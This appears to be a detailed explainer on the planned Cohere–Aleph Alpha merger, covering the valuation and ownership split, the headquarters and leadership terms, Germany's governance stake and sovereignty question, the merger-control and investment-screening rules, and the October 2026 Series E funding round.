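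The two companies' revenue may also differ in quality. Aleph Alpha spent €16.0 million in 2025 on services bought from others, equal to 39% of its sales. Subtracting this leaves €25.5 million, or 11% of the combined total with Cohere's $240 million. That is close to the reported split, but the comparison is uneven because it doesn't subtract Cohere's own costs, such as computing power, which Cohere doesn't publish. Still, a buyer normally pays less for revenue that a company largely passes on to its suppliers, and less still for a business that is growing by 34% and losing €34 million a year.

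### Other reasons for a 10% stake

Aleph Alpha's government customers are probably the best reason to pay more than its accounts alone would justify. Its revenue of €41.5 million includes what public bodies already pay, but not the value of its relationships with them to Cohere, which could offer its own models to the same ministries and state administrations. According to The Next Web, Cohere would have needed years to enter European government markets without Aleph Alpha. The benefit is hard to price because future contracts depend on tenders that Cohere could lose.

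Aleph Alpha's staff were also worth something, because experienced AI researchers are expensive and slow to hire. Patience counts 450 employees at Cohere, and Aleph Alpha would have had about 300 after the job cuts planned for early 2026. Aleph Alpha was therefore bringing about 40% of the combined workforce in return for 10% of the shares, though headcount is a poor guide to value. At $2 billion, Cohere would be paying nearly $7 million per employee, so the staff can explain only part of the price.

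Patience also sees a good fit between the products. Cohere has strong models but has relied on large American cloud companies or on its customers' own computers to run them. PhariaAI would give it ready-made software for deploying them in regulated organisations, although it would add much less if Cohere chose to use its own agent product, North, instead.

A German base has value because some European buyers want a supplier under European control. Cohere could have opened a German office without buying a company, as it did in Paris in September 2025, but it would not have gained an established local business. The base's value depends on whether European buyers accept a Canadian-owned company as sovereign.

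Schwarz Group's promised €500 million is a weaker reason to give Aleph Alpha's owners a larger stake than it seems. If Schwarz receives Cohere shares or repayment rights in return, giving Aleph Alpha's owners extra shares as well would mean Cohere pays twice for the same money. The investment justifies a larger stake only if Schwarz would not have made it without the merger, or if it offered better terms because of the merger. Thomas Hutton, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that "the real power is likely to be shared", since the German side supplied essential capital and political backing. This suggests that Aleph Alpha's owners had more bargaining power than their company's results alone would have given them.

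Part of the money may not buy Cohere shares at all, because the Financial Times described it as "including equity and research funding".

### Political support or expected growth

The argument that politics inflated the $20 billion value begins with how the deal was paid for. The two companies were exchanging shares, and no outside investor had put in money at that value when the figure appeared. Cohere was also preparing to raise money, and the companies said in Schwarz Digits' April release, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*, that its Series E was "already attracting strong interest". A high reported value would have helped them ask for a high price, but no one has said who supplied the figure, so this is only a possible motive.

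Both governments supported the deal. A spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry told the Financial Times that the deal had "high geostrategic and economic value", and the newspaper expected the German government to become an anchor customer. The Next Web presumed that the two governments' support partly explained the premium over earlier valuations. As of early May, however, the German government had no record of any commitment resulting from the digital minister's talks with the companies, so any premium investors paid in April for German orders was based on expectation.

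Government money may also have affected the later funding. In September, Deutscher cited a Globe and Mail report that a consortium backed by the Canadian government could invest another $3 billion. A government may accept a high price to keep an AI company in the country, so its participation is weaker evidence of commercial value than a private fund's.

Heise questioned whether either company was the AI leader the digital minister had suggested. Patience wondered whether sovereign AI would last as a market or was mainly a reaction to trade tensions and US-China rivalry. He argued that commercial customers ultimately choose on performance and cost.

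However, Cohere's growth could explain most of the increase in its value. An ARR that almost quadruples in a year grows by about 12% a month. At that rate, it would multiply by 2.2 in the seven months from September 2025 to April 2026. If investors had kept paying the same multiple of revenue, Cohere's value would have risen from $7 billion to about $15 billion without any political premium, leaving less than $3 billion of the $18 billion unexplained. But reports in September were still using the $240 million figure, so it is uncertain whether Cohere kept growing at its 2025 pace.

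Market forecasts offered some support. ITPro cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that sovereign AI will account for $600 billion of the $1 trillion spent on AI services by 2030, and a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on sovereign cloud services will triple within a few years. Revenue of $2 billion would be a third of 1% of McKinsey's $600 billion. But a forecast for a whole market, which presumably includes data centres and consulting as well as models, is weak evidence of how much Cohere can win.

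The French company Mistral's valuation is better evidence, since Mistral sells to similar customers and investors paid cash for its shares. In early September it announced that it was raising €3 billion at a post-money valuation of €21 billion (about $25 billion), BetaKit reported. That makes $20 billion for Cohere and Aleph Alpha look more plausible. But the round came more than four months after the April reports, and investors may also have paid more for Mistral because European governments want their own AI supplier.

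Government demand is both political and commercial. A ministry that buys Cohere's software because it distrusts American suppliers still pays for it. Political support inflates a valuation when investors count on orders or funding that never arrive. At least recently, Aleph Alpha's political support had not come as subsidies; the company declared in the Lobbyregister that it received no public grants above €10,000 in 2025.

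As of September, growth was a stronger argument for Cohere's higher value than for Aleph Alpha's. Aleph Alpha's revenue grew by a third in 2025, too little to explain why its value had roughly tripled. Its owners gained mainly because they were being paid in Cohere shares at Cohere's new, higher value. Their 10% was only a little more than the older valuations would have given them, so any political premium was probably mostly in the $20 billion value, with little in the split. The signing did not test the $20 billion value, and investors first put new money into Cohere at a comparable price in the October round.

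## What the September 2026 agreement settled: name, headquarters and leadership

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, announced the signing on stage at ALL IN in Montréal. "We're creating a Canadian-German champion at the frontier on the world stage," he said, as quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026). Aleph Alpha co-founder Samuel Weinbach, who was also there, said yes when asked whether the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic.

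Cohere called the contract a "definitive business combination agreement" in its announcement, a term that fits either a merger or a purchase. The terms it disclosed cover the name, offices, workforce size and management. According to BetaKit, the biggest change since the April plan was to the headquarters.

| | April plan | September agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Cohere | Cohere |
| Headquarters | Global headquarters in Toronto, European headquarters in Germany | Dual headquarters in Toronto and Berlin |
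| Chief executive | Aidan Gomez | Aidan Gomez |
| Posts for Aleph Alpha's managers | None reported | Chief operating officer and chief research officer |
| Employees | More than 500 at Cohere alone | More than 1,000 in the combined company |

All of this takes effect only if the deal closes, which Riehl expected by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approvals.

### The name, the staff and Heidelberg

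Cohere wrote that the combined company would be "operating globally as Cohere". That settles the brand, but Aleph Alpha could still exist as a legal entity under its old name, and Cohere has not announced what will happen to product names such as PhariaAI. Aleph Alpha kept using its own name after the signing. In early October it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to the news agency dpa-AFX.

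The figure of more than 1,000 employees is higher than earlier numbers suggest. BetaKit counted over 500 people at Cohere in April. Aleph Alpha had about 300 if it made the job cuts it had planned, or 250 according to *Why Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha*, an April article. Together that makes little more than 800 at most. Cohere may have hired some 200 people over the summer, or it may have counted jobs it still meant to fill. Cohere gave no breakdown by country, so nobody can use the total to check later whether jobs stayed in Germany.

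Heidelberg loses its status as a headquarters. Deutscher describes it as Aleph Alpha's current head office, and the companies datelined their September release "Toronto and Heidelberg", although Riehl already calls Aleph Alpha "Berlin-based". Cohere plans to keep the Heidelberg office as a research centre but has not published a budget or a minimum number of researchers for it. It is also unclear how the centre would share work with Aleph Alpha Research, which the purchase does not include.

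Cohere did not say why it chose Berlin. The obvious reason is that the federal ministries are there, and government customers are a large part of what Aleph Alpha brings to the deal.

### What a dual headquarters means

"Headquarters" has no fixed meaning in company law, so a company can use the term for any number of its offices. It normally has only one registered office, in the country whose law governs it. Cohere is a Canadian company, and neither side has announced a new parent company in Germany. Canadian law will therefore almost certainly govern the combined company, including its directors' duties and its shareholders' rights.

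Under Canadian company law, fundamental changes such as a new corporate charter usually need two-thirds of the votes cast. If the reported 90/10 split is right and all shares carry equal votes, Aleph Alpha's former owners could not block such a change with their 10%. If Cohere comes under Canada's federal statute, at least a quarter of its directors must be resident Canadians. Ontario, where Cohere has its main office, dropped its residency rule in 2021.

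German law would still apply to the German business. If Cohere buys Aleph Alpha's shares, Aleph Alpha will probably remain a GmbH, with German employment contracts and data protection duties. But the owners of a GmbH can give its managing directors binding instructions, so a Berlin headquarters would not by itself stop Cohere's management in Toronto from deciding what the German company does.

Some companies with two headquarters have also had two parent companies. Until 2020, Unilever had a British and a Dutch parent, each with its own shareholders, and the two operated as one business under contracts between them. Cohere and Aleph Alpha have not announced a structure like this.

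Where managers work can matter as much for tax as where a company has its registered office. Canada treats a company incorporated there as a tax resident. Germany taxes a company on its worldwide income if it has either its registered office or its place of management, where people take the important day-to-day decisions, in Germany. If Gomez and his closest colleagues ran Cohere from Berlin, both countries could treat it as a resident, and it would have to rely on their tax treaty to avoid being taxed twice. Companies usually prevent this by keeping board meetings and top management in one country.

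A German subsidiary would pay German tax on its own profits in any case, but Aleph Alpha lost €34 million in 2025, and Gomez was aiming to make Cohere profitable by 2029, according to BetaKit.

In daily management, the company decides what the headquarters title means. Berlin would be a real second centre, rather than a large regional office, if some of the top executives worked there and could decide on budgets, hiring and products without asking Toronto. Cohere has not disclosed where its new executives will work, where the board will meet or which departments Berlin will run. It described the dual headquarters as something it had "plans" for, which is weaker than an obligation.

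The change from April is therefore mostly one of status so far. Germany was to get a European headquarters under a global one in Toronto, and now it gets one that is nominally equal. The new wording also had to be acceptable in Canada. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, had said in April that the company "will always remain headquartered" there, which remains true with a second headquarters in Berlin. *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026) reports that the Canadian government's investment in October came with a promise that Cohere would stay Canadian.

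### Who will run the combined company

Gomez remains chief executive. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, becomes chief operating officer and will lead what Cohere calls its "global operating model and organizational scaling", which probably means combining the two companies and managing their growth. Scheer previously founded fable+, a data analytics company that the consultancy Accenture bought. Martin Kon, a former YouTube finance chief, was previously Cohere's president and chief operating officer. He moved to an advisory role after the company's $500 million funding round in 2025, according to The Logic.

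Weinbach, who shares the post of chief research officer at Aleph Alpha, becomes chief research officer of Cohere. He joins a management team that includes Pineau, who used to head research at Meta, and Phil Blunsom, Cohere's chief technology officer. Cohere has not explained how the three will divide the work. Weinbach will have a lot of influence over future models if he directs all research, including the Toronto teams, but less if he carries out priorities set by Pineau or mainly looks after Heidelberg.

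Cohere announced only two appointments, so several people's positions are open:

- Reto Spörri, Aleph Alpha's other co-chief executive, has no announced role in the combined company. He could run the German business after closing, or leave.
- Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's founder, does not return. If he still owns 28% of Aleph Alpha, he would get about 2.8% of the combined company under a 90/10 split, before any later dilution.
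- Francois Chadwick, Cohere's finance chief, presumably stays, as do Pineau and Blunsom. Cohere announced no departures with the signing.

Weinbach's promotion fits his part in the deal from the start. He appeared with Gomez at the Berlin press conference in April, while Aleph Alpha's two co-chief executives did not. As a co-founder, he also links the combined company to Aleph Alpha's early research in a way that neither Spörri nor Scheer could.

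The companies have not disclosed the make-up of the board, which matters more than these titles because the board can appoint and dismiss the chief executive and approves budgets and acquisitions. Executives usually serve only as long as the board or the chief executive wants them. Scheer and Weinbach could both be gone within a year without Cohere breaking any promise it made in September, so their appointments give Germany influence for now but do not guarantee that it will last. A right to name directors would be much stronger, but nobody has said whether Aleph Alpha's shareholders, Schwarz Group or the German government will have one.

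### The governance safeguards

In the subheading of Cohere's September release, the companies advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" and repeated their commitment to invest in Canada and Germany, their "home countries", without giving an amount. In its own announcement, Cohere listed headquarters, research centres and leadership roles in both countries under the heading "Commitment to Canada and Germany". These are promises about where the company will have offices and staff. Governance safeguards would normally be rules about how decisions are made, such as vetoes, reserved board seats or limits on moving technology abroad. No itemised list of the promised safeguards has surfaced.

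The best indication of what they might be came ten weeks later, on 26 November, when *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (Knauth, 2026) reported that the German government wanted to take a stake in Cohere for one symbolic euro. The digital ministry had confirmed a report in *Der Spiegel* that the finance ministry had approved the stake. A ministry spokesperson said Germany would receive "concrete governance guarantees" to protect digital sovereignty. Cohere promised to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and development, and investment there.

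The spokesperson's phrase closely matches the September wording, so the two probably refer to the same arrangement, or to earlier and later versions of it. Neither Cohere nor the ministry has confirmed the connection.

At the reported value of $20 billion, one euro would buy about one seventeen-billionth of the company. Any influence the government has must therefore come from the special rights attached to its stake, which Knauth calls extensive. Governments have used this method before, often through a "golden share", which can give its holder a veto over particular decisions however small the stake is. Here, a veto could cover the sale of the German business, the closure of the Heidelberg centre or the transfer of important technology to another country. The government has not published which rights it will get.

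Germany's influence also depends on which company the stake is in. Rights in the Canadian parent could give it a say in decisions about the whole group, while rights in Aleph Alpha alone would cover the German business and leave Cohere free to move future work elsewhere. The ministry's confirmation refers simply to Cohere, which suggests the stake is in the parent.

Even without the details, the arrangement solves a problem the merger contract could not solve alone. If, for example, Cohere promised in the contract to keep 200 researchers in Heidelberg, Aleph Alpha would be unlikely to sue over a breach after closing, because Cohere would control it. Aleph Alpha's former shareholders might be able to enforce the promise, but they would own Cohere shares and might prefer that Cohere save the money. A government with its own rights would be outside Cohere's control and would have a reason to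 enforce them.

But the published commitments are too vague to test. "Securing" jobs could mean keeping every post or just not closing the site. The jobs in question could be the 350 Aleph Alpha had at the start of 2026 or the smaller number left after the job cuts. A commitment to investment means little without an amount and a date, and Cohere's penalty for missing any of these goals is unknown.

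The German government may follow its one-euro stake with a much larger one. *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026) reported that the government was already examining this, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed it to dpa, the news agency behind Knauth's report. Germany's position had changed considerably since May, when the government had no record of any commitments from the digital minister's talks with the companies.

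### Is the combined company sovereign for Germany?

Whether a German ministry or bank can regard the combined company as a sovereign supplier depends on what it wants to control. Some buyers mainly want to keep their data from outsiders. Others want to be sure nobody abroad can cut off or degrade a system they depend on, and some want the supplier itself to be German or at least European.

The companies have a good case on data. When a ministry runs Cohere's models on its own computers, Cohere has no access to the ministry's documents and can't switch the model off unless the software or the licence gives it a way to do so. For customers that prefer a cloud service, the companies plan to use Schwarz Group's STACKIT. Aleph Alpha already hosts its models entirely on European infrastructure, according to ITPro. Chadwick told Mukherjee and Ersen in April that the combined company would commit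 to working with such infrastructure and would "maintain the sovereignty requirements that are being addressed in Europe."

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026), apparently by Gomez, proposed replacing marketing labels with practical tests of sovereignty. One is whether the customer can adapt the model to its own needs and decide how and when to update it. Another is whether the infrastructure is inside the country and no outside party controls access to the software or hardware. Storing data in a regional data centre is not enough. These tests are sensible, and a buyer could write them into a contract. They also favour Cohere, because they concern how a customer uses the product and barely cover who owns the supplier.

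Canadian ownership also worries many German buyers less than American ownership does. Riehl notes that Cohere and the French company Mistral are the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China, which makes them attractive to customers that want to avoid both jurisdictions. The EU has recognised Canada's privacy law for businesses as adequate since 2001, so companies can send personal data there without the extra safeguards needed for transfers to many other countries. Some American influence remains, because US courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do business in the United States, and Nvidia is one of Cohere's investors.

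Gomez argues more broadly that full national independence in AI is unrealistic. He told Fortune (2026) that not every country would have each layer of the technology at home, from chips to software, and that countries should find several partners for those layers. This is hard to dispute, since even STACKIT needs chips that Germany does not make. He also wanted democracies to "back champions and not spread our bets." That would suit Cohere better than its customers, because Cohere would be one of the few champions that received the money, while a buyer that fears dependence usually gains from having more suppliers to choose from.

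The German government has accepted much of this reasoning. In Bundesregierung's *Zur Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr* (2026), a 7 May speech about the digital ministry's first year, the speaker said Germany needed its own rules, infrastructure and ecosystem for AI. The speaker then cited the merger as an example of how well German support for European AI models was working. The example is odd because the deal puts one of Germany's best-known AI developers under the control of a non-European company.

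The reported 90/10 split would give Cohere's shareholders control of the merged company, which is the main argument against calling it sovereign for Germany. It is also unclear whether Aleph Alpha's intellectual property would move to Canada, where BetaKit's anonymous source said Cohere's would stay.

Installing a model locally protects a customer's data, but it doesn't make the customer independent for long, because AI models become outdated quickly. If Cohere raised its prices sharply, dropped a product or focused on other markets, a German ministry could keep running the version it had, but without improvements and perhaps without security updates. In a serious dispute, the Canadian government could in principle restrict exports of the technology. This is unlikely between allies, but people buy sovereign AI partly because they no longer take alliances for granted.

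The two governments' interests could also conflict in less dramatic ways. Canada and Germany have both obtained promises that Cohere can easily keep while it is growing and can hire in both countries. If it ran short of money and had to close a research team, it might have to choose between Toronto and Heidelberg. A German veto could make closing the Heidelberg team harder, but it wouldn't fix the shortage of money.

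The German government's request for special rights suggests that it sees Canadian ownership as a concern. It also has another option. Under a plan published by the German digital ministry, BMDS, France, Germany, Mistral and the German software company SAP intended to sign a binding framework agreement by mid-2026 and introduce AI in public administrations between then and 2030. Mistral is also foreign to Germany, but it is subject to EU law and the EU's courts, while Cohere, a Canadian company, is subject to them only through its European business.

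On balance, the combined company can give German buyers control over their data and the systems they run if they get the right contract terms, but it would not be a German-controlled supplier. The special rights known so far would only limit what its Canadian owners can do. This is probably enough for a bank that mainly needs to keep customer records confidential. Knauth writes that defence is one of the fields in which Cohere is supposed to supply sovereign AI, but the arrangement is less suitable there because a military may need a system to work and improve for decades whatever happens to its supplier.

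The definition could decide who gets public money. The Decoder reported in April that Berlin planned to give sovereign AI priority in public procurement, and the future EU rules that heise described might add further criteria. If those criteria concern where the data is and who operates the system, Cohere could meet them through STACKIT and its German subsidiary. If they require European ownership, Cohere could not meet them with the reported 90/10 split unless European investors hold enough of the 90%.

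## Regulatory approvals and other conditions for closing

Neither company has published the closing conditions in the agreement of 16 September. In the April release on Schwarz Digits' website, the companies made the plan subject to approval by shareholders and unspecified authorities. In September, BetaKit reported that the deal still needed regulatory approvals and should close later in the year. CFi.CN also described regulatory approval as outstanding, but neither outlet named a regulator.

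Outsiders can only work out which authorities might have jurisdiction over the merger by applying the statutes to the published figures. The results below come from that analysis and are not evidence that either company has filed anything.

### Have the shareholders approved the deal?

It is unclear whether the shareholders have voted. Their approval was a condition in April. In September BetaKit mentioned only regulatory approval, but its short news item could easily have left out a pending vote. The main owners probably agreed before or at the signing, because a buyer rarely signs a definitive agreement for a private company without their support.

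The approval needed from Aleph Alpha's owners depends on how the deal is structured. In a share purchase, each owner transfers their own shares before a notary. To acquire the whole company, Cohere would need every owner to sign, unless the shareholders' agreement has a drag-along clause, which lets a specified majority force the others to sell on the same terms. Such clauses are common in companies with venture capital investors, but whether Aleph Alpha has one is not public. For a full legal merger, German law requires approval by at least three quarters of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting.

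Jonas Andrulis, the founder who left Aleph Alpha, could have blocked a full legal merger alone if he still had the 28% he held in January and his shares carried ordinary votes. In a share purchase, he could not have stopped the others from selling, but if he had refused to sell and there was no drag-along clause, Cohere would have ended up with only 72% of Aleph Alpha.

The board of a Canadian company like Cohere can normally issue new shares without a shareholder vote. But investors in private companies often negotiate a right to veto large acquisitions or share issues, so Cohere may have needed the consent of some of its investors.

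### German merger control

Companies may complete a merger above a certain size only after the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, has reviewed and cleared it, according to the authority's *Merger control*. A simple case takes up to a month, and an in-depth review normally ends within five months of the notification.

Under Section 35 of the German Competition Act, a merger is generally notifiable if it meets every condition of either of two tests. Germany added the transaction-value test in 2017 to catch expensive purchases of young companies with little revenue. The figures in the last column are for 2025 and exclude Schwarz Group.

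| Condition | Turnover test | Transaction-value test | Cohere and Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined worldwide turnover | Over €500 million | Over €500 million | About €240 million at most |
| German turnover of one company | Over €50 million | Over €50 million | Aleph Alpha: about €37–39 million; Cohere: not public |
| German turnover of the others | Over €17.5 million for a second company | Not over €17.5 million for the target or any other company | Aleph Alpha is above €17.5 million |
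| Value of what the buyer pays | No condition | Over €400 million | About €1.7 billion, from the reported terms |
| Target's operations in Germany | No condition | Substantial | Substantial |

The worldwide total assumes that Cohere's 2025 revenue was no more than the $240 million (about €200 million) usually quoted. The German figure for Aleph Alpha assumes that Germany still accounted for 90 to 95% of its business, the share Andrulis gave in 2024.

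The reported price is well above the €400 million threshold, as is the €650 million implied by Cohere's September 2025 valuation. But both tests require more than €500 million of combined turnover, and the two companies had less than half of that. Aleph Alpha's German sales are also too high for the transaction-value test. On the 2025 figures, Cohere and Aleph Alpha would not have to notify the merger in Germany.

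Delaying the closing until 2027 could change the result, because the tests use turnover from the last financial year before the merger takes effect, which would then be 2026. If Cohere's ARR kept growing at its 2025 pace, its 2026 revenue would be roughly €420 million. Adding Aleph Alpha's revenue, projected at its own 2025 growth rate, gives about €480 million, just short of the threshold. To meet the tests, Cohere would also need German sales of more than €17.5 million, or more than €50 million if Aleph Alpha's German sales stayed below €50 million.

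### The Microsoft/Inflection decision

The Bundeskartellamt has already applied the transaction-value test to an AI company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection AI, the American developer of the chatbot Pi, and obtained rights to use its technology, but didn't buy the company. After examining Microsoft's contracts with Inflection and its shareholders, the Bundeskartellamt concluded in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) that hiring the staff, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, amounted to a takeover.

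The deal was worth more than €400 million, but Pi had too few users in Germany for Inflection to have substantial operations there. The authority therefore ended its proceedings without judging the deal's effect on competition.

Aleph Alpha's staff, customers and research are mainly in Germany, so it clearly meets the condition that Inflection failed. Cohere on its own, however, is too small to meet the turnover conditions on the buyer's side, which Microsoft met.

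### Would Schwarz Group's turnover count?

Schwarz Group had sales of about €175 billion in its 2024 financial year, most of it from Lidl and Kaufland. If its turnover counted as part of Cohere's, the merger would meet the ordinary turnover test, because Schwarz would exceed the €500 million and €50 million thresholds and Aleph Alpha would exceed the €17.5 million threshold.

German law treats companies under common control as one, so it matters whether Schwarz controls the buyer. Schwarz's stake of about 20% in Aleph Alpha probably doesn't matter, because Schwarz is on the selling side and the authority counts the turnover of the business sold.

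Schwarz's shareholding alone would not give it control. On the April figures, $600 million would buy about 3% of a $20 billion company, and Schwarz's share of Aleph Alpha's 10% would add about 2%. At Cohere's older valuation of $7 billion, the total would still be about 10%. But a small shareholder can have joint control if it can veto the budget, the business plan or the appointment of senior managers. The rights attached to Schwarz's investment are not public. Investors of this size usually get protection against new share classes or a sale on bad terms, which doesn't give them control, so Schwarz's turnover probably doesn't count.

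Schwarz's investment in Cohere could have needed a separate clearance. German merger control covers purchases of 25% of a company, and smaller stakes that bring "competitively significant influence". The rule on influence may explain why Schwarz said in January that its purchase of Bosch Ventures' shares in Aleph Alpha needed regulatory approval, although it would end up with only about 20%. The €500 million Schwarz has promised Cohere is above the €400 million deal-value threshold, and Schwarz easily meets the turnover conditions for a buyer. It is unclear whether the investment gives Schwarz enough influence and whether Cohere does enough business in Germany.

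*Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere*, a dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung, calls the investment a *Beteiligung*, German for a stake in a company. The report appeared on 29 October, when the first part of the funding round closed. Any clearance for shares or rights that Schwarz received that day should have come before then, but it would not have covered the merger with Aleph Alpha.

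### EU merger control

The European Commission reviews mergers between larger companies, and its review replaces those of the EU's national competition authorities. The EU Merger Regulation has two sets of thresholds:

- Under the main test, the companies together have worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion, and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU.
- Under the alternative test, worldwide turnover is more than €2.5 billion, and at least two companies each have more than €100 million in the EU. In at least three member states, the companies together must also have more than €100 million, with at least two of them above €25 million each.

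Neither test applies if each company earns more than two thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

Aleph Alpha's turnover of €41.5 million is too low to meet either EU merger test. Counting Schwarz's turnover with Cohere's wouldn't help, because at least two separate companies must each reach the EU threshold. An ordinary EU review is therefore very unlikely.

National authorities can also refer smaller mergers to the Commission. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the American gene-sequencing company Illumina, that a country cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. The Commission then stopped examining Microsoft and Inflection on 18 September, which left the case to the Bundeskartellamt. Some countries can still review deals below their usual thresholds. Italy used such a power to refer Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli software company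 Run:ai, which the Commission cleared in December 2024. Aleph Alpha has so little business outside Germany that another country would have little reason to do the same.

### German screening of foreign investors

Germany's economy ministry can review purchases of German companies by investors from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. Unlike merger control, this screening concerns public order and security and has no minimum turnover or price. The ministry can prohibit a purchase or attach conditions to it. The rules are in the Foreign Trade and Payments Act and an accompanying ordinance.

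These rules apply to a Canadian company buying all of Aleph Alpha, even if it buys through a European subsidiary. It is unclear whether Cohere must notify the ministry. In listed sensitive sectors, a buyer must notify the ministry if it acquires at least 10% or 20% of the votes, depending on the sector, and may not complete the purchase before clearance. For all other companies, the ministry can open a review of purchases of 25% or more for up to five years after signing.

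The list includes AI but defines it narrowly. It covers products that use AI to solve specific problems, can optimise their own algorithms and could be used for one of several dangerous purposes, including automated cyberattacks, impersonating people to spread disinformation, and some kinds of surveillance. Aleph Alpha sells software for administrative and industrial work, but a broad reading could include it because people can also use a general language model to write disinformation in someone else's name. Some of Aleph Alpha's contracts may also fall into another listed category, such as software made specifically for critical infrastructure.

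Even if notification isn't compulsory, Cohere can ask the ministry for a certificate of non-objection, which removes the risk of a later review. Cohere would have good reason to want one because Aleph Alpha's customers include federal and state authorities. Investment screening is therefore the most likely of the outstanding "regulatory approvals", though BetaKit's use of the plural may mean that the companies expected more than one.

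The ministry has two months to decide whether to open an in-depth review. If it opens one, it has another four months from receiving the complete documents to finish, and it can extend this in difficult cases. An in-depth review begun in November would probably run into the spring of 2027. The deal can realistically close in 2026 only if the ministry clears it in the first stage or finishes the second unusually quickly.

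A ban is hard to imagine. It would need the approval of the government, whose digital minister publicly welcomed the deal in April, as MLex reported. In late August the government also invited Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, to speak about AI and the economy at a cabinet retreat, according to the agency summary *Bericht*. Canada is a NATO ally, and the ministry's concerns in recent years have mostly been about Chinese buyers.

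Conditions are more plausible. On 3 July, a news agency relayed a Handelsblatt report that the merger was taking longer than some participants had hoped. The unresolved points included protective rights for the German government, the number of employees Cohere would take on and the future management. Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Schwarz Digits replied jointly that they remained determined to merge. The government was therefore negotiating safeguards more than two months before the signing, so the ministry may have less need to impose its own.

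Knauth reported on 26 November that the finance ministry had approved the federal government's one-euro stake in Cohere. German budget law generally requires the ministry's consent before the federal government acquires a stake in a private company. This consent applies to the government's shareholding and does not clear the merger. The economy ministry is responsible for investment screening. The companies may have made the government's special rights a closing condition, but they have not said so.

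Economy minister Katherina Reiche is also preparing a new law to protect German business, especially from Chinese influence, according to *Wirtschaftsministerium plant schärfere Investitionsprüfungen* (2026). The law was still a draft in early October, two weeks after the signing, so the existing rules apply to a closing in 2026.

### The Investment Canada Act

Canada reviews foreign investments under the Investment Canada Act. The act does not cover Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha as such, because the buyer is Canadian and the target is German.

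Aleph Alpha's owners would together receive only about 10% of Cohere's shares, and a foreign investor with less than a third of a company's voting shares generally doesn't acquire control under the act. But the act's national security rules also cover minority stakes. Canada looks more closely at investors owned by foreign states and at investments in sensitive technologies, including AI.

The German government's one-euro stake fits both descriptions, and any veto attached to it could affect decisions in Canada. The Canadian government is unlikely to object, since it has supported the alliance from the start, but it could ask for limits on Germany's rights.

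### The deal's status in December 2026

By early December, there were no reports that an authority had cleared or blocked the merger, or that the companies had closed it. Knauth's article of 26 November describes the merger as agreed and does not mention a closing. The September forecast of a closing by the end of the year could still come true.

The press coverage also mentions no filings. Merger control filings are easy to check because the Bundeskartellamt and the European Commission both publish lists of notified mergers. The German economy ministry doesn't publish its screening cases, and a review there could end without any announcement. If the ministry doesn't open an in-depth review within two months, the law treats the purchase as cleared. For a notification in the second half of September, that period would have ended in the second half of November, so the absence of news doesn't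 suggest a problem.

Aleph Alpha was still presenting itself as a separate company on 3 October, when dpa-AFX reported the release of its Kolibri model. A photo caption on the website of Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen, a regional newspaper publisher, mentions only a recent agreement with Cohere. This is to be expected before closing, because merging companies that need clearance must continue to operate independently until they get it.

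If the deal is a share purchase, the commercial register will provide better evidence. After a change of ownership in a GmbH, the notary must promptly file a new list of shareholders, which the public can look up. A list naming Cohere or one of its subsidiaries as the owner would show that the shares had changed hands, even if the companies had not yet announced it.

### What happens if a condition fails

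Merger agreements usually set a "long-stop date", often six to twelve months after signing. If the conditions are unmet by then, either side can normally withdraw, unless its own breach caused the delay. The two sides can also extend the deadline or renegotiate. They can waive conditions that exist only to protect them, such as a requirement that key employees stay, but not a clearance that the law requires. German law treats a purchase completed without a required clearance as ineffective, and the authorities can impose heavy fines.

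Some agreements also include a break fee, which one side pays if the deal fails for specified reasons. When the main risk is regulatory, the buyer often pays the fee. Cohere has disclosed neither a long-stop date nor a break fee, so outsiders can't tell how long the companies are prepared to wait or which side would pay if the deal failed.

A deal can fail because a government review takes too long, even if the government never blocks it. The Taiwanese chip supplier GlobalWafers offered to buy Siltronic, a German maker of silicon wafers, but Germany's economy ministry had not finished its review when the offer's deadline passed on 31 January 2022. The takeover lapsed and GlobalWafers had to pay Siltronic €50 million. Cohere's position is easier because the German government wants this deal, and two private companies can extend a deadline more easily than the bidder in a public takeover.

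If the merger failed, Aleph Alpha could continue alone for a while, since its cash would last well into 2028 if it kept shrinking at the 2025 rate. But the company would have to look for new funding or another buyer after its owners had agreed to sell and two of its senior managers had been chosen for posts at Cohere.

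## How the October 2026 funding round changed the valuation and the ownership

On 29 October 2026, six weeks after the merger agreement was signed and before the merger had closed, Cohere (2026) announced the "initial close" of its Series E funding round. The round's target is up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion). Amounts below are in US dollars unless marked C$.

A funding round can close in several parts. Investors who are ready commit their money at the first close, and others can join later, usually at the same price. The target is therefore the amount Cohere hopes to raise, and the company may have secured much less by 29 October.

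### Who invested and how much they committed

Schwarz Group's companies lead the round, according to Dina (2026), in *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E*. The named investors and their known amounts are:

| Investor | Known amount | Other connection to Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Group companies | $600 million, promised in April | Part-owner of Aleph Alpha, cloud supplier |
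| Government of Canada | Up to $1.14 billion | Earlier funder, has agreed to use Cohere's tools |
| Nvidia | Not disclosed | Existing shareholder, sells AI chips |
| Bell Ventures | Not disclosed | Bell Canada is a customer |
| Inovia Capital, Prosperity7 Ventures | Not disclosed | Existing shareholders |
| Bullhound Capital | Not disclosed | None known |

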